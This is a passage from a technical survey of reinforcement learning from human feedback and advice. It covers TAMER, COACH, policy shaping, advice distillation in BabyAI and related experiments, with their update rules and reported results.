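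### TAMER: predicting the teacher's signal

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) assume that the teacher has already thought about where an action leads. In the key-and-door room, she approves of a step towards the key because the key will later open the door. The agent therefore only has to predict which action she would approve of most, without adding up future rewards.

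The agent keeps a model Ĥ(s, a) of the signal it expects for action a in state s. The model is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the situation and what the action changes. When the teacher gives a signal h, such as +1 or −1, the agent updates the weights w:

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

w ← w + α × error × features(s, a)

If the model predicts 0.2 and the teacher presses "good" (+1), the error is 0.8 and the prediction rises. The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction. It needs no random exploration, because each "bad" lowers the prediction for the chosen action until another action has a higher one. This can fail if the teacher doesn't know a better action exists.

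When the teacher presses nothing, the model stays as it is. She may have looked away, or left because she was satisfied.

### Which action was the press about?

People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, so an agent that acts several times a second may have acted again before the person's signal arrives. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) therefore spread each signal over several recent steps. They assume a probability distribution for the delay and give each step credit equal to the probability that the signal was about it.

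For Mountain Car, where the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the current step began 0.1 seconds before the press, it receives no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The four steps before it receive 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the credit. The agent blends the features of these steps in the same proportions, predicts the signal from the blend, and corrects the weights as before.

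### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, where each action is the final placement of a falling piece. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. They trained the agents with two keys, without learning how the agent worked. The instructions that Knox and Stone (2009) published on the *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* allow about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real training.

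By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, with human teachers | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
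| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The agent therefore learned quickly from human signals but stopped improving at a low level of play. The teachers gave more feedback in each game up to the third, then sharply less. Most had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspect that the learning algorithm limited the agent's performance, since other programs that adjusted their weights in small, constant steps also did badly at Tetris.

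In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 attempts, and the first agent counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two versions of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-attempt version throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and then roughly matched it. Agents trained by the five best teachers outperformed both versions, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

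### Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling

The original TAMER relies on features a designer has chosen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that the agent could learn from the screen image. They chose Bowling, an Atari game in which standard deep reinforcement learning scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training.

Fifteen minutes of button presses are too few to train a large network from scratch. Before the teaching began, the researchers therefore used screens from random play to train the image-processing part of the network to compress 51,200 pixel values into 100 numbers. Only the small remaining part had to learn from people. The agent also stored every signal and updated the network from stored signals every 10 steps, while people gave a new signal only about every 25 steps.

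Nine people played two games themselves, practised teaching for 10 minutes and then taught an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. On average, the agents passed their teachers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their teachers. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same screen images, and their agents learned nothing useful.

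A Deep TAMER agent practised Bowling for less than half an hour in total, far less than the agents in the Atari preference experiments practised their games. But those experiments did not include Bowling, which suits live feedback unusually well because each throw produces a visible result within seconds.

Bowling also showed how much the assumed delay matters. Teachers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. Warnell and colleagues had assumed that all delays up to 4 seconds were equally likely, which puts about half of the probability between 2 and 4 seconds. Eight other people trained agents with a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, in which most delays are under one second. It puts only about 1% of the probability between 2 and 4 seconds, and these agents learned less well.

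### COACH: better or worse than usual

TAMER treats the teacher's signal as a property of the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) show in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the signal also depends on what the agent was doing before.

They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green squares. In the first two attempts, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others an alright dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. People rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first step of the detour, the average rating was +9.8 after the bad dog, −18.3 after the alright dog and −10.8 after the good dog. On average, people praised the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

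The advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, behaves in the same way:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the reward it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage resembles the regret in the previous section, but it compares behaviour with the agent's current policy rather than the best possible one.

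Suppose the dog can take a bad route worth 2, a detour worth 5 or the best route worth 8. If it always takes the bad route, the detour has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3. Once it always takes the best route, the detour has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3, and the best route has an advantage of 0. A teacher who gives signals based on the advantage can praise a halfway solution, criticise it later, and stop commenting once the agent has learned.

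Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second model, called the critic, to estimate the advantage. COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", uses the person instead. After a signal f, it changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive signal moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying unlikely actions less often.

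COACH accounts for the trainer's reaction delay by applying each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of past actions, so that each signal affects several of them.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. The teacher could give −1, +1 or +4. With −1 or +1, the trace shrank by 5% per step, so an action from one second earlier received about a fifth of the full credit. With +4, it shrank by only 0.01% per step, so an action from a minute earlier still received over 80%. This let the teacher reward a long sequence at once. After teaching the robot to follow a ball, the teacher used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

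With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but neither of the two that combined skills, and it kept forgetting what it had learned. The researchers traced the forgetting to TAMER's update rule. If rapid presses have taught the model to predict a signal of +5 for standing still, a later press of +1 produces an error of 1 − 5 = −4, so the praise lowers the predicted signal for standing still. With COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

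This is weaker evidence than the dog experiment because the only teacher was one of the authors, who used the training strategies COACH was designed for, and because the results are descriptions rather than scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

### Policy shaping: evidence that the action is right

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each press as an unreliable statement about whether the action was the best one. Their algorithm is called Advise, although it uses good-or-bad marks and not advice in the sense used here. It assumes that the teacher is right with probability C. If Δ is the number of "good" marks minus the number of "bad" marks for an action in a given state, then

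P(action is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

Suppose a teacher who is right 80% of the time has marked an action "good" three times and "bad" once. If the action is right, the probability of those four marks in that order is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, which is 16 times smaller. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the action is right with probability 16/17 ≈ 0.94. The formula gives the same answer with Δ = 2, because one "good" and one "bad" cancel out:

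0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

With a teacher who is right 55% of the time, the same marks give only 0.60. At 50%, they give 0.50, and the agent learns nothing from them.

If only one of four possible actions can be best, the starting probability is lower. With no marks on the other three, the probability becomes 0.8² / (0.8² + 3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.84.

Unlike TAMER and COACH, Advise also uses the environment's reward. The agent learns from experience how likely each action is to be best, multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the teacher's marks, and rescales them to add up to 1. If experience gives the marked action a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, combining them with the teacher's probabilities raises the marked action to 0.64. If the teacher is wrong, further experience can still outweigh her marks.

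Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man (5×5 squares) and Frogger (4×4), and compared it with three methods that first turn each mark into a number of points. They scored total reward over 300 attempts on a scale where 0 is the agent learning alone and 1 is the maximum. When the teacher marked every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Reward shaping, which adds the points to the environment's reward, scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher marked half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still led in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.05. In Pac-Man, Advise scored 0.13 and reward shaping 0.17. The best method there used the points to influence the choice of action and scored 0.25.

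Advise's main practical benefit was that it had only one parameter to set, C. The other methods needed settings that depended on the size of the task, and when these were left unchanged in a larger version of Frogger, the methods had almost no effect. But C has to roughly match the teacher's actual reliability. When the researchers set C to 0.55 for a teacher whose true value was 0.8, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without a teacher.

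### What people's marks and silences mean

The simulated teacher in those experiments knew the best action in every state. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to mark recorded Pac-Man moves as correct or bad, and compared them with a simulated teacher that marked the same moves. The agents then practised for 1,000 games, using the marks as a fixed guide.

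| Teacher | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Human | 462 | 413 |

The people were more useful because they recognised several ways of winning. The researchers had built the simulated teacher around only one, so it marked any departure from that one as bad. A program that accepted every winning move might have matched the people.

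People gave no mark for about 30% of the moves. Treating silence as "good" improved learning, even when the researchers had told people that the agent would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. This may not hold elsewhere, because the recorded moves were better than random, so even marking all of them "good" helped more than marking all of them "bad".

### When the teacher means something else

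A teacher doesn't know which meaning an algorithm assumes. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined what happens with three kinds of signal:

- **Reward:** the immediate reward for the step, with no thought for what comes later.
- **Policy:** 1 if the action matches what the teacher would have done, and 0 if not.
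- **Advantage:** how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour.

TAMER, Q-learning and a new version of COACH each practised in a 10×10 grid world for 150 attempts of up to 1,000 steps. Q-learning and the new COACH learned well from policy, reward and advantage signals. TAMER learned from policy signals, but had difficulty with advantage signals and failed with reward signals.

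Reward signals mislead TAMER. Suppose a teacher presses "good" only when the agent reaches the goal. TAMER learns that the last step is good but predicts zero for every action elsewhere, so its predictions don't guide the agent toward the goal. Q-learning passes the value of the last step back to earlier ones, as in the key-and-door example. The teacher's signals are accurate, but TAMER treats them as if they already accounted for each action's later effects. The failure may be uncommon in practice, since Shah and colleagues cite evidence that people don't usually give immediate rewards of this kind.

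The original COACH has a different problem with reward and policy signals, because it ignores the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. In one example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 immediately and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left.

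The new version, E-COACH, corrects this by multiplying the signal at step t by γᵗ. It also keeps a trace e of all the actions in the attempt, without letting it fade:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × f × e

If the signals are rewards, each action receives credit for all the rewards that follow it, which is what the agent should maximise. If they are advantages, the later ones average to zero, so only the action's own advantage remains. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of signal, though it may reach only a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve but larger ones might.

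### Praise that keeps the agent from finishing

Suppose the agent is three steps from the exit of a maze and has 64 steps left. The teacher presses "good" (+1) for each step towards the exit and gives no signal for a step away. If the agent treats the presses as rewards to add up, walking straight out earns 3 points, while stepping forward and back until time runs out earns 32. This is a positive-reward loop, in which the agent repeats the praised steps and never finishes.

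A teacher could prevent this loop by pressing "bad" (−1) for each step back, which would make every round trip worth zero. But Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier findings that people give more praise than criticism. Griffith and colleagues ran into the same problem with reward shaping, even though their tasks deducted a point for every step. In Frogger, they had to limit each mark to 1 point because larger values could trap the agent in an endless loop when marks were rare or unreliable. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came close and drove it away.

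TAMER avoids the incentive because it doesn't add up future praise, so a longer attempt has no extra value. It picks the step towards the exit each time because that step has the highest predicted signal. It could still go in circles if mistaken marks made two neighbouring squares point to each other, but a "bad" from the teacher would break the circle.

COACH relies on the teacher to give feedback that matches the advantage function. Once a step is routine, its advantage is close to zero, so the teacher should stop praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues mention positive-reward loops as a reason for their approach but don't test whether COACH avoids them. If a teacher keeps praising every forward step, COACH has no other protection against these loops, and a long trace would also strengthen the backward steps that preceded the praise.

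E-COACH also adds up signals. The proof for policy signals assumes that correct actions can keep earning 1 forever, so it does not cover a maze where the attempt ends at the exit. In such a maze, the 32-point loop would beat the 3-point solution. E-COACH still did well with policy signals in the grid experiment.

In policy shaping, the agent earns no points from the teacher for repeating a step. Another "good" only makes the agent more certain that the step is right in that state, and the environment's reward still gives it a reason to finish the task.

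### Asking a crowd only where the agent is uncertain

A teacher who judges actions as they happen wastes some effort on ones the agent has already mastered. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise so that the agent waits until an attempt is over, then asks only about the actions it was least sure of. The teacher's reaction delay also no longer matters, because each question is about a specific action.

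The agent calculates the probability p that an action is best, using both earlier marks and its own experience. If there are N possible actions, complete ignorance means p = 1/N, so the method rescales p to make that value correspond to 0.5:

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)]

uncertainty = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p′)

With four actions, a probability of 0.25 gives the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit, while 0.9 gives 0.22 bits. The agent ranks the actions it took in the attempt and asks about the highest-ranked ones.

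The marks came from four simulated trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agent didn't know these figures and estimated each trainer's reliability by comparing the marks with one another and with its own experience. Even the worst trainer can help, because the agent can reverse marks once it knows they are usually wrong. In a separate Pac-Man test, agents that estimated reliability did well whether the marks were right 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the time. Agents that assumed 80% did best when this was correct and poorly otherwise.

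Erskine and colleagues compared three agents on a 5×5 Pac-Man board, a taxi task and four maps of Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross ice without falling into holes. One agent learned without good-or-bad marks, one asked about random actions, and one asked about uncertain actions. The scores below measure performance over 1,000 attempts, averaged over 50 runs, and are comparable only within a row.

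| Task | No marks | Random questions | Uncertain actions | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.91 | 632.02 | 660.77 | 4.5% |
| Taxi | 201.33 | 209.19 | 209.75 | 0.3% |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.00 | 32.88 | 34.76 | 5.7% |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.24 | 38.30 | 38.59 | 0.8% |
| Frozen Lake, medium | −0.01 | 31.38 | 35.14 | 12.0% |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.00 | 19.12 | 26.40 | 38.1% |

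Receiving any marks made far more difference than choosing the questions well. On Frozen Lake, agents without marks learned almost nothing. Asking about uncertain actions helped most on maps with narrow passages that the agent had to get through. The researchers suggest that on an open map, an agent may be uncertain because several actions are equally good, so the answer matters little.

The simulated trainers made each mistake independently, which makes errors easier to average out. A person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again, as Cederborg and colleagues point out, and a group of people may share the same misunderstanding. The gains might therefore differ with a real crowd.

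## Telling the agent what to do next: advice in BabyAI and maze tasks

A teacher can give advice by naming the action the agent should take, instead of marking an action "bad" and leaving the agent to find a better one. But naming the right action at every step is nearly as much work as doing the task, so researchers have looked for ways to give less advice. One is to give advice only at certain moments, and another is to name a goal that covers many steps.

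### Choosing when to speak

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let a teacher name the right action only a limited number of times. Both teacher and student were programs. The teacher had already learned the task, while the student was learning it by trial and error and treated each advised action as a lucky exploratory move. The teacher could observe the student's situation and actions but not its internal workings.

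Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for spending the advice:

- **Early advising:** the teacher gives advice at every step until none is left.
- **Importance advising:** the teacher speaks only in states where the choice of action matters enough.
- **Mistake correcting:** the student announces its next action, and the teacher speaks only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** the teacher predicts the student's next action from its behaviour in the previous attempt, and speaks if it expects a mistake in an important state.

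The teacher calculates importance from its own Q-values, its estimates of the reward still to come:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction where going right is worth 400 points and going left, towards a ghost, is worth 50. The importance is the difference, 350. In a corridor where the two directions are worth 400 and 390, it is 10. With a threshold of 200, the teacher gives advice only at the junction. The teacher may still waste advice there if the student already avoids ghosts, which is why the last two rules also depend on what the student is about to do.

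In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, enough for about half of one well-played game. Students generally learned fastest with mistake correcting, and importance advising was usually slightly better than early advising. The best timing depended on the student. Students that described the game with 16 simple features could reach about 2,600 points and gained most from advice in their first ten games. Students that used seven features designed more carefully could reach about 3,800. When their teacher used the same features, these students benefited significantly from corrections spread over 100 games but not from early advising.

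Predictive advising sometimes worked as well as mistake correcting, without requiring the student to announce anything, but it depends on good predictions. In Pac-Man, teachers usually predicted about 80% or more of the student's actions correctly. In Mountain Car, where the budget was 100 pieces of advice, they predicted only about half correctly, and predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising.

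A teacher can also help a student with more potential. Students with the seven better features learned faster when teachers with the 16 simple features corrected their actual or predicted mistakes, and the students later outperformed their teachers.

The comparison somewhat favours the three rules that use a threshold. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher-student pair and reported the best, while early advising had nothing to tune. They also gave the students low initial Q-values. With high ones, a student keeps trying actions it has not tried before and is slow to repeat those the teacher recommended.

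In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found that choosing a good teacher program for Pac-Man depends on the coefficient of variation of its scores (their standard deviation divided by their mean) as well as on its average score. For example, two teachers that both average 3,000 points have coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5 if their standard deviations are 300 and 1,500.

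### When the adviser may be wrong

The Pac-Man teachers had mastered their task, but a language model that has never practised in BabyAI is a less reliable adviser. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) let a learning agent ask small language models for its next action. Before each question, their system predicts the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve the agent's reward. It asks only if this estimate exceeds the cost of the question after subtracting a margin for error. A separate check can reject the suggested action.

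The agent made 60 attempts at each of two tasks: going to the only object in a room, and going to a named object among others. The table gives the average reward with the smaller of two language models and, in brackets, the total number of questions.

| Task | Never ask | Ask at nearly every step | Ask selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only object | 0.093 (0) | 0.056 (3,408) | 0.122 (75) |
| Named object | 0.124 (0) | 0.054 (3,413) | 0.116 (59) |

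Constant advice made the agent worse because the model's poor suggestions kept overriding an improving policy. Selective advice helped on the first task and made no significant difference on the second. The larger model gave almost the same results.

Shihab and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between choosing carefully when to ask and asking the same number of questions at the start of training. In a longer run of 500 attempts, the advantage over never asking also faded until it was no longer significant. Early advising was therefore harder to beat here than in Pac-Man. One likely reason is that the Pac-Man teacher judged importance with fully learned Q-values, whereas this agent had to estimate the value of advice while still learning the task.

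Advice that is too general can also harm learning. Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice, which a teacher gives before learning starts, from contextual advice, which applies to the agent's current state. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned significantly worse after receiving the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". In a block-stacking task, an agent that asked an expert for advice when it was uncertain earned more reward than one without advice. The two experiments used different tasks, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from when the advice was given.

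Another safeguard is to let the agent learn whether to trust the adviser. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) added a language model's suggested action to the agent's observations. The agent's reward depends only on the task, so it can learn to follow the suggestion in some situations and ignore it in others. On three BabyAI tasks, agents reached set levels of performance up to nine times faster, and the benefit was greater on harder tasks.

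### How many demonstrations BabyAI takes

A teacher who can do the task could demonstrate it instead of giving advice. The BabyAI experiments show how many demonstrations a network needs when it starts with no knowledge of the task. The 2018 figures in the table are estimates by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues. The 2020 figures come from *BabyAI 1.1*, in which Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues improved the network and the way it represents each square. That study tested only a few fixed numbers of demonstrations, so the network may need fewer than the table lists. The bot gave the demonstrations in both cases.

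| Task | Demonstrations for 99% success, 2018 | Smallest number tested that reached 99%, 2020 | Average actions per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 49,670–62,010 | 5,000 | 5.4 |
| Go to a named object | 148,500–193,200 | 50,000 | 5.0 |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 204,300–241,200 | 500,000 (98.6% with 100,000) | 6.1 |
| Put one object next to another | 244,600–322,700 | 100,000 | 12.4 |
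| Go to a named object in a maze of rooms | 341,100–408,500 | 100,000 | 56.8 |

With the same teacher and format, a better learner needed about a tenth as many demonstrations on the first task. The numbers are still far too large for a person to provide. At one action per second, 50,000 demonstrations of going to a named object would take about 70 hours, and 100,000 demonstrations in the maze would take nearly 1,600 hours.

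With a million demonstrations per level, Hui and colleagues reached at least 99% success on 15 of the 19 levels. They reached 90.4% on the hardest level, which combines all the skills, and 84% on a level where the agent had to work out for itself that it needed to unlock a door.

Earlier training can reduce the number of demonstrations an agent needs to learn a new task. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues first taught an agent to go to named objects. It then needed 71,200 to 88,900 demonstrations to learn to pick up objects, about a third of the usual number. But an unsuitable earlier task can increase the number needed. An agent that had practised in a maze with only one object needed more demonstrations to learn to find named objects in a maze than an agent that started from scratch.

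### Learning to follow advice

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* describes a method in which an agent first learns the general skill of following advice, which a coach then uses to teach it new tasks. The training has three phases.

In the first phase, "grounding", the agent practises simple tasks while the coach gives advice. The agent receives the advice as part of its observation, as in Jain and Grossmann's method, but here the coach also rewards it for following the advice. The result is an advice-following policy q(a | s, τ, c), which gives the probability of action a in state s, for task τ and advice c. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise the expected sum of these rewards:

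maximise E[ Σ r(s, a, c) ]

Following advice is easier than solving the task because the reward arrives sooner. When the BabyAI coach named each action, the researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considered only the reward for the current step and did not have to assign credit across steps. For other forms of advice they used 0.25, which reduces a reward four steps away to 0.4% of its value.

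In the second phase, "improvement", the coach guides the advice-following policy through a new task. The system records the attempts and trains another policy, π(a | s, τ), to choose the same actions without seeing the advice:

maximise E[ Σ log π(a | s, τ) ]

This is behaviour cloning, except that the agent produces the demonstrations itself while the coach guides it. In the third phase, "evaluation", the new policy performs the task alone.

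Suppose the agent can already follow waypoints but has never seen a locked door. The coach directs it to the key, tells it to interact there, and then directs it to the door. The agent can follow this advice without understanding the reason for it. After enough such attempts, the new policy learns to fetch the key when its task is to open a locked door.

The coach only needs to know what should happen next, even if they can't perform the task themselves. In one test environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" has to walk through a maze. The researchers had no way to demonstrate this task by hand, but a person can easily point to the next corner.

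### From single actions to subgoals

Agents struggle to learn the meaning of abstract advice by trial and error. An agent told to "pick up the yellow key" may need to take a dozen correct actions before it receives any reward for following the advice. The researchers therefore use simple advice to teach abstract advice, which they call "bootstrapping".

The agent first learns to follow a simple form of advice, such as named actions. The coach then uses this advice to guide it through training tasks, and the system stores each step with the matching abstract advice. For example, it may store "turn left", "move forward" and "pick up" with the subgoal "pick up the yellow key". A second policy learns to predict the same actions from the state and the subgoal, without the action advice. Only the simplest form of advice requires reinforcement learning.

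Bootstrapping was much more efficient than teaching each form of advice from scratch, and it worked even where reinforcement learning had failed. The ant, for example, barely improved when trained to follow waypoints by reinforcement learning alone.

How the coach expresses the advice also matters. If the agent is at (1, 4) and should go to (3, 7), the coach can give the destination or the offset from the agent's position, (2, 3). Both contain the same information, since the agent knows where it is, but agents learned to use offsets far more easily.

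The three forms of advice in BabyAI differ mainly in how often the coach has to give it. The last column shows each form applied to the key-and-door room, assuming a 20-step solution.

| Advice | Example | How often | Pieces of advice for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Turn left" | Every step | 20 |
| Waypoint | The offset to a square, and whether to interact with an object on the way | Every 2 to 20 steps, 11 on average | About 2 |
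| Subgoal | "Pick up the yellow key" | Once per subgoal | 2 |

Agents given action or direction advice needed no more environment steps to learn than agents given waypoints or subgoals, and sometimes fewer. Waypoints and subgoals are more abstract and are given less often, which reduces the teacher's effort but leaves more for the agent to work out.

### Adding advice after the attempt

During the improvement phase, the coach normally has to be present for every attempt. The researchers also tested a version in which the agent attempts the task alone with its current policy π, and the coach then adds waypoints or subgoals at several points in the recording. The advice-following policy q uses them to produce a better action for every step, and π learns to copy these actions.

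If the agent walked to the locked door without the key, the coach could attach "pick up the yellow key" to that part of the recording. The policy q would then supply the turns and moves that lead to the key from each square the agent visited. As in DAgger, the agent learns what to do in states it has reached through its own mistakes, but the teacher does not have to name every action. The process has to be repeated during training because the agent reaches new states as it improves.

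This worked at least as well as live advice in the point maze, where the agent is a simple moving point, and in the ant maze, but it did worse in BabyAI. The researchers don't establish why. Misread subgoals are one possible cause, since they would put wrong actions into the training data.

### What the advice saved

The researchers measured the results in advice units, counting each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one. A scripted coach gave the advice in most experiments.

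The clearest gain came in the point maze. With waypoints given as offsets, the agents needed one-eighth as many units as with demonstrations, and less than one-twentieth as many as with reinforcement learning that gave a reward at every step. These totals cover four test mazes and include the units used to teach the agents to follow advice. According to the researchers, four test mazes were enough to justify this initial training.

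If learning to follow advice takes G units, and a new task takes d units with demonstrations but only c with advice, the two approaches use the same total after G/(d − c) tasks. If G is 50,000 and advice saves 5,000 units per task, they are equal after ten tasks. The researchers expect that the ant would need many more than the three mazes they tested to reach this point, so the method suits agents that must learn many related tasks.

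The BabyAI results were weaker. The researchers used grids of 22×22 squares and let the agent see the whole grid, unlike in the standard version. The seven test tasks included finding an object among 60 others and opening locked doors, which the agent had never encountered before. Final success rates ranged from 10% to 66% across tasks with the best form of advice, 4% to 60% with demonstrations, and 0% to 18% with reinforcement learning. Advice had the highest average on every task, but on five of the seven its results overlapped with those for demonstrations, given the variation between the three runs.

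Naming every action was about as efficient as demonstrating, which makes sense because both require one unit per step. Waypoints and subgoals can be more efficient, but only if the agent interprets them correctly. On one BabyAI task, the agent occasionally misinterpreted them, which cancelled out the advantage.

### When the agent misreads the advice

An agent may appear to understand advice when it is responding to something else. If a door is usually in front of the agent when the coach says "open the door", the agent may learn to react to the door and ignore the words. This mistake only shows up in new situations. About half of the BabyAI policies for following waypoints or subgoals did poorly in the test environments. The researchers retrained these policies with fewer than 4,000 extra samples, collected by guiding the agent with simpler advice.

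Misread advice also limits how well the new policy can perform, because it copies whatever the advice-following policy does. In two of the ant mazes, agents trained with advice stopped improving before they reached full success. Reinforcement learning had no success there at first but was almost perfect after a million advice units. Advice therefore has the greatest advantage when the teacher has little time and an imperfect policy is acceptable.

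The researchers suggest switching to simpler advice when an agent gets stuck. A coach might say "pick up the key", see the agent stall at a corner, and then name the next few actions. Simpler advice could also help with tasks that can't be described using the subgoals the agent knows.

Most of the scripted coaches never made mistakes. In one point-maze test, the researchers replaced some waypoints with neighbouring squares, and performance clearly dropped when there were many errors. The coach kept giving the wrong waypoint for as long as it would have taken to reach the right one. A person might do better, because they would probably notice the problem and correct it.

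### Thirty minutes with human coaches

The researchers also compared the methods with people doing the teaching, all of them from the University of California, Berkeley. The agents had already learned to follow advice from a scripted coach, so each person spent their 30 minutes only on the new task.

In BabyAI, the task was to open a locked door, with the key always in the same place. Some people gave waypoints by clicking on the screen, and others demonstrated the task with the arrow keys. The agents trained with waypoints had a slightly lower average success rate than those trained with demonstrations, and their success rates varied more. Several participants found the clicking interface awkward, while the people giving demonstrations were more familiar with arrow keys, so the difference partly reflects the interface.

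The ant learned about as much from 30 minutes of human coaching as a reinforcement learning agent did with 3,000 more advice units from a scripted coach. But each condition had only three runs in BabyAI and two with the ant, and the researchers call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Pointing in the right direction

To give action advice, the teacher must know the right action, which is difficult when the agent can choose any angle. It is easier to give a hint such as "more to the left." This falls between advice and a correction, because the teacher responds to something the agent did and says how to change it, but doesn't give the improved action.

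Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a model on such hints so that the teacher does not have to keep giving them. For an agent that chooses a direction, each hint h is clockwise, anticlockwise or "already right". The model φ learns to predict a small change ε × h for any state and action. The agent then applies it repeatedly to its own proposed action:

a ← a + φ(s, a)

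Suppose a robot proposes a heading of 80° when 20° would be best. If the model predicts a change of −20° each time, the heading becomes 60°, 40° and then 20°. At that point the predicted change should be close to zero, and the process stops. During training, the model guides the agent in every second attempt, and the agent explores on its own in the others. The guidance ends after a set number of attempts. Reinforcement learning continues to use the environment's reward, so the agent can improve beyond the hints.

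Schiavi and colleagues compared hints, good-or-bad marks and demonstrations in two simulated tasks. In billiards, the agent chose the direction of each shot. In navigation, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles and received a positive reward only on arrival. The teacher was a trained agent in billiards and a path-planning program in navigation.

| Task | Hints | Good-or-bad marks | Demonstrations |
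|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 500–1,000 labels, which cut practice by about a third | About five times as many for the same benefit | Similar or slightly worse results with the same number |
| Navigation | 350–500 labels | Almost ten times as many | 50–100 labels |

Demonstrations probably did so well in navigation because heading roughly towards the goal usually works, and a few examples are enough to teach that. A simple rule to walk towards the goal produced almost the same results.

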